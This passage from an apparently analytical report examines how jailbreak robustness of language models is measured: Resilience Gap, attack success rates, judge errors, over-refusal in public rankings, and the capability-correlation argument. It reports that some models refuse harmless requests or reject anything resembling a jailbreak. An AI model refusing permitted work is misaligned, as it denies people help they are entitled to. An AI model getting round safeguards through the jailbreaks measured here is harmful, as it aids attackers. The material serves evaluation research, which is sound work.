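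Greater capability could also make outside safeguards less effective. The Institute points out that a weaker filter may be unable to read a language or encoding that the model it guards understands. Protection can also vary for the same model, since some customers get interfaces without certain safeguards and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch the filters off. An effort figure therefore describes a product at a particular date, unlike a capability score, which is usually about the model itself.

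### The Resilience Gap

A low success rate under attack may simply mean that a model refuses most harmful requests anyway. To measure the effect of the jailbreak itself, a tester can send the same requests with and without it. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, do this for eight open-weight models. MLCommons is an industry and research consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Its measure, the Resilience Gap, is

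RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

where NVR, the non-violating response rate, is the share of answers that don't break the benchmark's safety standard. A model that gives safe answers to 95% of plain requests and 80% of jailbroken ones has a gap of 15 percentage points.

Maple and colleagues used 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of hazard, and results from 11 fixed attacks. On average, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points. If the overall figure weights all eight models equally, the five larger ones had an average gap near zero (about −0.5 points). Maple and colleagues call the difference between the groups preliminary because there are so few models.

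Three of the larger models had negative gaps, so they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may be truly robust, but Maple and colleagues suggest other explanations. A model may fail to understand the altered request, or the judge may make different mistakes on the two sets of answers. Some developers may also have trained their models to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request inside it is harmless. Such a model would refuse a jailbroken request that it would have answered without the jailbreak.

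A model that refuses every harmful request has a Resilience Gap of zero, but so does a model that answers every one, because it has no safety to lose. A base model with no refusal training could therefore get an excellent score. The gap is useful only alongside the baseline, and Maple and colleagues advise reading both together with capability scores, since a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe".

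Subtracting does cancel one kind of judge error. In the notation used earlier for judges, the measured rate of unsafe answers is FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α, where α is the true rate. If the judge's error rates are the same with and without the attack, the measured gap is

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

Subtracting the unsafe-answer rate without an attack from the rate under attack cancels the false positives they share. The remaining error shrinks the gap between the two rates without changing its sign. This matters for the MLCommons benchmark, whose automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. The cancellation fails if the judge errs more often on jailbroken answers, which are often stranger than plain ones.

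### Percentage points, ratios and log-odds

The size of a loss also depends on the unit it is measured in. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* sent 400 harmful requests to each of 12 models, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak templates. The log-odds shift in the table is the log-odds of success with the template minus the log-odds without it.

| Model | Parameters | Plain ASR | Wrapped ASR | Uplift, points | Log-odds shift |
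|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 59.0 | 2.90 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 49.6 | 2.30 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 16.8% | 65.2% | 48.4 | 2.23 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 43.2 | 2.28 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% | 20.6 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 42.4 | 2.39 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% | 35.0 | 2.39 |
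| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 14.0 | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 10.8 | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.8% | 12.0% | 10.2 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not public | 2.0% | 13.4% | 11.4 | 2.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | 1.8% | 9.4% | 7.6 | 1.73 |

In percentage points, the smallest Qwen model loses more than five times as much safety as the largest. On the log-odds scale, all 12 models lose a similar amount, between 1.7 and 2.9. As a ratio, the largest Qwen model does worse than the smallest, because the template multiplies the attack success rate by 7.0 for the largest and 6.0 for the smallest.

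These results are compatible because the models have different baseline success rates. A log-odds shift of 2.3 multiplies the odds of success by about 10. That raises a success rate of 11.8% to 57%, an uplift of 45 points, but raises a rate of 1.8% to only 15.5%, an uplift of 14 points. A template that shifts the log-odds of both models equally therefore looks about three times as damaging to the weaker model in percentage points.

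The right unit depends on the question. Percentage points show how many more harmful answers an attacker would get. Log-odds are better for testing whether larger models resist the template itself more strongly, because a floor or ceiling on the success rate distorts them less. Ratios are hard to compare across models, because a model that starts at 16% can reach at most about six times its baseline, while one that starts at 1.8% could in principle reach 55 times.

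The study gives the models' sizes but not their capability scores, so the rank correlations here use parameter count for the ten models whose size is public. A positive value means larger models tend to be safer.

| Measure | Rank correlation with size, ten models |
|---|---|
| Attack success, plain requests | 0.91 |
| Attack success, wrapped requests | 0.96 |
| Uplift in percentage points | 0.96 |
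| Log-odds shift | 0.55 |
| Log-odds shift, corrected for assumed judge errors | −0.08 |

Fisher's approximation gives an interval of 0.85 to 0.99 for the 0.96 figure and −0.12 to 0.88 for the 0.55 figure. The last row uses the study's correction, which assumes that the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes. The study did not measure those rates. A 1% error hardly matters when the measured rate is 70%, but it accounts for more than half of a measured rate of 1.8%. If the judge wrongly counted more than about 1.8% of failures as successes, the lowest plain rates could consist entirely of mistakes.

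So a benchmark built on these templates would track model size very closely if it reported success rates or percentage-point losses, and perhaps not at all if it reported log-odds shifts. The weak correlation in log-odds does not prove that size is irrelevant, because the shifts differ so little that sampling error determines much of their order. This is particularly true among the large models, where the spread is no wider than chance would produce.

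Most of the difference between small and large models was visible without any jailbreak. Wrapping the requests greatly raises the estimate of danger but hardly changes the order of the models. The plain and wrapped success rates have a rank correlation of 0.96 across all 12 models. The percentage-point uplift has an ordinary correlation of 0.996 with the wrapped success rate, so on these data, reporting it as a separate measure of robustness mostly repeats the success rate.

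The models differed in how they were run as well as in size. The study ran those below 8 billion parameters in compressed form on a free cloud processor and reached the rest through hosted services, some of which may have filtered requests. Such a filter could greatly change the uplift in points. If one had stopped nine in ten harmful answers from the smallest Qwen model, with or without a template, its uplift would have fallen from 59.0 points to 5.9, while the ratio would have stayed at 6.0. Phi-3.5-mini also breaks the trend in success rates, with a rate less than half that of the slightly smaller Llama model. This may reflect better training, but Phi-3.5-mini was also the only compressed model that always produced its most likely next word, which can change how often a model refuses.

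On the same log-odds scale, the MLCommons rise from 11.08% to 18.65% is a shift of about 0.6, well below the smallest shift in the table. The MLCommons average covers 11 attacks, some of which were less effective than role-play and templates, and five of its eight models are large. Both studies measure the loss of safety under fixed attacks, so the size of the loss reflects the attacks as much as the models.

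### Over-refusal and two public rankings

Refusing harmless requests, or over-refusal, can improve effort measures and the Resilience Gap just as it can improve an attack success rate. Two rankings from December 2026 handle this problem differently. One is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, the security company that helped run the 2025 agent competition. The other is the Safety Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026).

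| | Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks | Artificial Analysis Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| What the score counts | Chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards | Refusals of harmful requests, combined with answers to harmless ones |
| Harms | Chemical and biological weapons, scored separately | Harms with no legitimate use, from several areas |
| Models | 54 | 56 |
| Effect of refusing everything | Best possible score | Loses credit on harmless requests |
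| Refusals by the model and by its interface | Not separated in the score | Examined separately |

Gray Swan's measure is close to a plain attack success rate, and it uses both single messages and longer conversations. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. The rates were 2.3% and 3.3% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates don't measure whether the safer models also refused more legitimate questions from chemistry students.

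The unit also affects how large the difference between models appears. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest of 24 models to break, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. The gap is only 11 percentage points, but an average attacker would need about 330 attempts for each success on the first model and 9 on the second.

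The Safety Index combines four public tests with one that Artificial Analysis built to see whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. It therefore mixes ordinary refusal with resistance to jailbreaks. The score is a mean that weights refusing harmful requests more heavily than answering harmless ones.

The choice of weight can change the ranking. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. If the refusal rate on harmful requests counts for two thirds of an ordinary weighted average, B scores higher, 91.7 to 88.7. If it counts for nine tenths, A scores higher, 95.2 to 90.5, and a model that refused everything would score 90. A high weight makes sense for the catastrophic harms the index covers, but it reduces the penalty for over-refusal.

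For its Safety Index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker could do the same. This is a fair way to estimate what an attacker can get, but it favours closed models in a comparison because they keep whatever filters their developers have added. Gray Swan's tracker also shows a gap between open and closed models, with open-weight models faring worst, according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026).

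Artificial Analysis plots both its Safety Index and the refusal rate against its index of general capability. The strongest models are mostly closed, so filters on closed models could produce an upward trend by themselves. Comparing only open-weight models, which the firm shows separately, would remove this source of the trend.

Separating refusals by the model from refusals by the interface is of limited help, because the model only sees the requests that the filter missed. Suppose that a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests, and the model refuses another 5% and answers the last 5%. The model has refused half of the requests that reached it, but those requests may be unusually well disguised, and nobody outside the company can tell how the model would have answered the other 90%. To find out, the developer would have to let testers attack the model with its filters switched off, and publish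 the refusal rate beside the one for the complete product.

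## Whether a correlation with capability shows that a benchmark does not measure safety

When safety scores rise with capability, a critic can argue that the benchmark doesn't measure safety at all. The argument has four steps:

1. Across models, the score rises with capability.
2. So the benchmark measures capability.
3. Developers will make models more capable anyway.
4. So a better score is not progress on safety, and safety researchers should put their effort elsewhere.

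For jailbreaks, the first step is true only for some attacks and sets of models. Even where it is true, the other steps need separate support.

### The version that Ren and colleagues defend

Ren and colleagues come close to the second step in their preprint, where they write that a benchmark with a high correlation "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". They are more careful in the conference version, where they call a strong correlation "a good outcome" if the benchmark measures something meaningful, because larger models may then mostly solve the problem.

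The main conclusion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* is that safety researchers should prefer problems that will persist in larger models, and that capabilities researchers can take care of the rest. The reasoning is similar to that of "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that AI methods designed to get the most from a fixed amount of computing power keep losing to methods that improve as computing power grows. The paper adds that there may be little computing power for safety once AI systems automate AI research, and that it would be a waste to spend it on making models more intelligent.

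Ren and colleagues advise researchers to choose benchmarks with a low capabilities correlation, but also to look for safety methods that raise it. The conference paper's example is training on human feedback, which made larger models less toxic when ordinary pretraining had not. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a researcher picks a problem that larger models don't solve, finds a training method that lets them solve it, and then moves on. Ren and colleagues add that even a high correlation may not be enough to fully achieve a safety property.

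However, this advice is hard to combine with the second step. If a new kind of refusal training worked better on larger models, HarmBench's capabilities correlation might rise from −0.3 to 0.8, even though its requests, attacks and judge stayed the same. It would be strange to conclude that HarmBench used to measure safety and now measures capability.

The team's post also distinguishes "hill-climbing" benchmarks, which researchers try to optimise, from "diagnostic" ones, which check whether a model has reached some level of capability. The advice covers only the first kind. A developer who runs a jailbreak test before release to decide whether the model needs more protection can learn something from it even if the correlation with capability is 1.

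### Whether a correlated benchmark measures capability

One reader of the post objected that more capable models tend to be newer, so their developers had more safety research to draw on. Safety work alone could then produce the correlation. Suppose robustness depends only on safety spending, with a correlation of 0.9, and spending has a correlation of 0.8 with capability. If nothing else links capability and robustness, their correlation will be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. That is higher than the average correlation of 0.675 among the capability tests in the preprint. The benchmark would look like another capability test, even though making a model more capable would not raise its score.

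One of the paper's authors replied that nobody should read the correlations as causal and called them a practical starting point for predicting which safety problems will persist. The author thought the method makes most sense within one class or family of models. Even there, safety training can vary along with capability.

Wang and colleagues found that something other than measured capability affects jailbreak scores. They compared seven developers with at least three models each. After they adjusted for capability, the developer still accounted for more than half of the remaining variation in scores (an effect size of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1). Differences in safety work are an obvious explanation, but the team's simple capability score may miss other abilities that differ between developers.

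Ren and colleagues worry about the jangle fallacy, the mistaken belief that two things are different because they have different names. If a safety benchmark and a capability exam rank models in the same order, they may measure the same thing. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. But correlated quantities can still be different. Shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children of different ages because both increase as children grow up, but shoe size is not a measure of vocabulary.

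Whether a test measures what it claims to measure is a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing of interest. Evidence can come from the content of the test, from how well its scores predict behaviour in real use, or from correlations. A test should correlate with other tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and less with tests of different things (discriminant validity). A correlation with capability is evidence only about discriminant validity. The paper reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the papers gave some evidence of construct validity, and that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

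Desai and colleagues suspected that BBQ, a test of social bias, measures reasoning when researchers score it by accuracy, so they examined both its correlations and its questions. Its average correlation with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than with other bias tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The kind of question BBQ uses may explain why. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

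Capability is enough to pass AdvGLUE, but on HarmBench a model that recognizes a disguised harmful request still has to refuse it. A strong correlation with capability would therefore be weaker evidence for HarmBench than for AdvGLUE that the benchmark measures only capability.

Sometimes a score really does mix a safety property with capability, and then researchers can try to separate them. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model that is 70% confident is right 70% of the time. The Brier score, which researchers often use to measure calibration, is the sum of two terms:

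Brier score = E[(*p* − *c*)²] + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]

Here *c* is the model's confidence, *p* is how often it is right at that confidence, and lower scores are better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24. One that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0 + 0.09. Both are calibrated, but the more accurate model gets a better score. Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between accuracy and calibration when they measured calibration with the Brier score, but only 0.201 when they used the first term alone. The second step of the argument is therefore correct for the Brier score, at least when researchers use it to compare different models.

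Ren and colleagues prefer to build this separation into a benchmark instead of asking people to use a mixed score carefully. They report that BBQ presented its unambiguous questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but that developers still advertised the results as safety scores.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) attempts a similar separation for honesty, partly in response to safetywashing. It tests honesty apart from factual accuracy because a model can be wrong without lying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B (72.9% against 64.4%), but both scored about 56% for honesty. The equivalent for jailbreaks is to report separately how often a model complies and how useful its answers are.

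Whether a benchmark seems to track capability can depend on the metric. Wang and colleagues scored the same answers in several ways on R-Judge, which tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in an agent's records. The correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1, which rewards a model for catching unsafe records, but 0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe.

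### Whether robustness will improve by itself

Developers will very probably keep making models more capable. But the argument also assumes that robustness will keep rising with capability after safety researchers stop working on it. Suppose that attacks succeed 80% of the time on any model without refusal training, however capable it is, and that each month of training halves the rate. A developer trains its first model for one month, its second for two and its third, the most capable, for four. The rates are 40%, 20% and 5%, and the capabilities correlation is 1. If the developer concluded that capability alone prevents jailbreaks and skipped refusal training for a fourth, still more capable model, attacks on that model would succeed 80% of the time.

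Some real models fit this pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is capable and very easy to jailbreak. In Ren and colleagues' data, refusal to help with cyberattacks rises with capability among chat models but not among base models.

Ren and colleagues accept part of this objection. Their preprint recommends measuring correlations again as developers adopt new training techniques, and one of them, replying to comments, did not expect old correlations to hold for models with new safety methods. They could add that developers can repeat a known training method as routine work, so researchers are free to study other problems. That is reasonable as long as the method keeps working, but attackers respond to each defence, so current refusal training may not stop later jailbreaks.

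A correlation with capability can also change direction. Larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA, according to *The MASK Benchmark*, but by 2024 scores closely followed capability.

The fourth step confuses the claim that a model is harder to jailbreak with the claim that the developer's safety research made it so. Suppose a new model resists more jailbreaks only because it is better at spotting disguised requests. The developer can truthfully make the first claim but not the second. Jailbreak resistance that improves with capability is still a safety property, because attackers get less help from the model whatever the cause.

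Ren and colleagues don't deny that a benchmark can correlate with capability and still measure safety, since they call a strong correlation a good outcome. They care about "differential" progress, which means improving safety relative to a model's other properties. Their advice is about where additional research does the most good, and it can be sound even if the benchmark measures safety well.

Still, researchers may have good reason to work on a problem that greater capability will eventually solve. A rank correlation only compares how models are ordered, so it can't show when attacks will become rare. If larger models will resist requests for help with biological weapons in three years, a method that achieves the same result today could prevent harm in the meantime.

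### What a low correlation can mean

A low correlation with capabilities does not show that a benchmark measures safety, as Ren and colleagues warn in both versions of their paper. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining undesirable behaviour as any answer that contains the word "hibiscus". A benchmark that used this definition would be precise and probably almost unrelated to capability, but useless as a test of safety.

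Noise is a more common cause of low correlations. For ordinary correlations, random error has this effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of safety score × reliability of capability score)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between models. Suppose the true correlation between a safety benchmark and capability is 0.8, and the capability score has a reliability of 0.95. If the safety benchmark is so small or erratic that its reliability is 0.2, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.95 × 0.2), or about 0.35. Correlations below 0.4 count as low in the preprint, so a developer could bring a benchmark under that threshold by making it less reliable.

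A correlation can also weaken when many models reach the maximum score. In Wang and colleagues' study, half the models always refused one of the jailbreak templates. After adjustment for capability, results on that template had a correlation of only 0.50 with AgentHarm, compared with 0.72 for the average of three templates. A correlation can also weaken when the models sampled are similarly capable.

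A faulty judge can hide most of the differences between models. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), a specialised classifier found 97% of the harmful answers, while three general language models acting as judges found between 6% and 65%. Suppose three tested models give harmful answers to 20, 40 and 60 of 100 requests. A judge that finds only 6% of those answers would report about 1, 2 and 4 on average, and chance could easily change the order. The study also found that adding one refusal sentence before a harmful answer reversed 39% to 88% of the language models' verdicts, so a model that refuses at first and then helps could look safe.

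A low correlation between the parts of a benchmark doesn't prove that the benchmark is bad. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs of health that need not correlate with one another, yet it is useful. Jailbreak robustness may be similar, because a model can resist role-play attacks and still be vulnerable to encoded requests.

If five models become steadily harder to jailbreak as capability rises, the capabilities correlation is 1. Suppose the developer of the least capable model then makes it refuse every request, harmful or not. It becomes the hardest of the five to jailbreak, and the others each drop one place. The squared differences between the capability and robustness rankings are 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the correlation falls to 1 − (6 × 20)/120 = 0.

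Suppose the developer instead leaves the weakest model unchanged and adds an excellent filter, which stops nearly all jailbreaks and lets harmless requests through. The rankings are the same as in the first case, so the correlation is again 0, even though this product is safe and useful and the first was useless. Only a test with harmless requests would tell them apart. If the developer had added the filter to the strongest model, the protection would be just as real, but the correlation would have stayed at 1.

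Some real models are milder versions of the model that refuses everything. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a refusal test partly measures general caution. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues calculated the F1 score of a program that calls every record unsafe. If π is the share of records that are unsafe, the score is 2π/(1 + π). With π = 0.527, the program scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models.

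### Correlation and slope

The slope that a reader asked Ren and colleagues to report combines the correlation with how much the scores vary. For ordinary correlations, the formula is

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of safety scores / standard deviation of capability scores)

The table shows two imaginary benchmarks.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between capability and robustness | 0.90 | 0.35 |
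| Standard deviation of attack success rates | 1 point | 20 points |
| Expected fall in attack success for a model one standard deviation more capable | 0.9 points | 7 points |

If capability causes the trend, a developer could announce a 7-point improvement on benchmark B without doing any safety work, even though B's correlation is low enough that it should be fairly safe from safetywashing by the preprint's rule of thumb. The gain on A would be only 0.9 points, which is too small to advertise.

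One of the authors replied that the team had not thought closely about the choice and had used correlations as a standard measure for every benchmark. The author largely agreed with the reader. If scores hardly vary among models of very different capability, a method aimed at safety will usually stand out, because capability alone can't produce a large gain. The author added that this is not always true, and that scores can be close together for reasons unrelated to the benchmark's quality. For example, scores would also hardly vary if an attack worked 98% of the time on every model.

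The slope also helps in judging a particular announcement. Suppose the attack success rate on benchmark B falls from 40% to 15%, and the new model is one standard deviation more capable than the old one. The trend would account for 7 of the 25 points, and the other 18 may come from safety work. However, the attack success rates of equally capable models on this benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 × √(1 − 0.35²), or about 19 points, so 18 points is no larger than the usual difference between such models.

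Slopes have two weaknesses. They depend on the unit, such as percentage points or log-odds. And if safety spending rises with capability, the slope includes the effect of that spending, just as the correlation does.

### Robustness and expected harm

Ren and colleagues reject the idea that capability is a rising tide that makes AI safer overall. A more capable model may resist more attacks, but an attacker who succeeds can do more with it. Maple and colleagues likewise define risk as a combination of how likely a harmful outcome is and how severe its consequences are. In the simplest form, for a single attempt,

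expected harm = chance of a successful attack × harm if it succeeds

If a new model halves the chance that a jailbreak succeeds but triples the harm from a successful one, expected harm rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). The risk from the model can therefore rise even if the developer lowered the success rate through real safety work and a jailbreak benchmark measured that change perfectly.

If the attack success rate falls from 40% on an old model to 15% on a new one, it falls by a factor of about 2.7. With the same number of attempts, expected harm then falls only if a successful attack does less than about 2.7 times as much harm as before. If the new model attracts twice as many attempts, the limit is about 1.3 times. These limits are becoming easier to exceed because the jailbreak tax, the ability a model loses when it is jailbroken, is shrinking for strong models.

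The harm from a successful attack is hard to estimate. It need not grow in proportion to a model's scores on capability tests, since correcting one serious error may turn useless instructions into dangerous ones. It also depends on the alternatives, because an attacker gains little by jailbreaking a protected model if an unprotected one gives equally good help.

To estimate this harm, a developer has to find out what the model can do without its safeguards, for example by testing its hazardous knowledge with WMDP. Accuracy on WMDP closely follows general capability. Ren and colleagues consider such tests valuable because this correlation helps to predict which dangers will grow as models improve.
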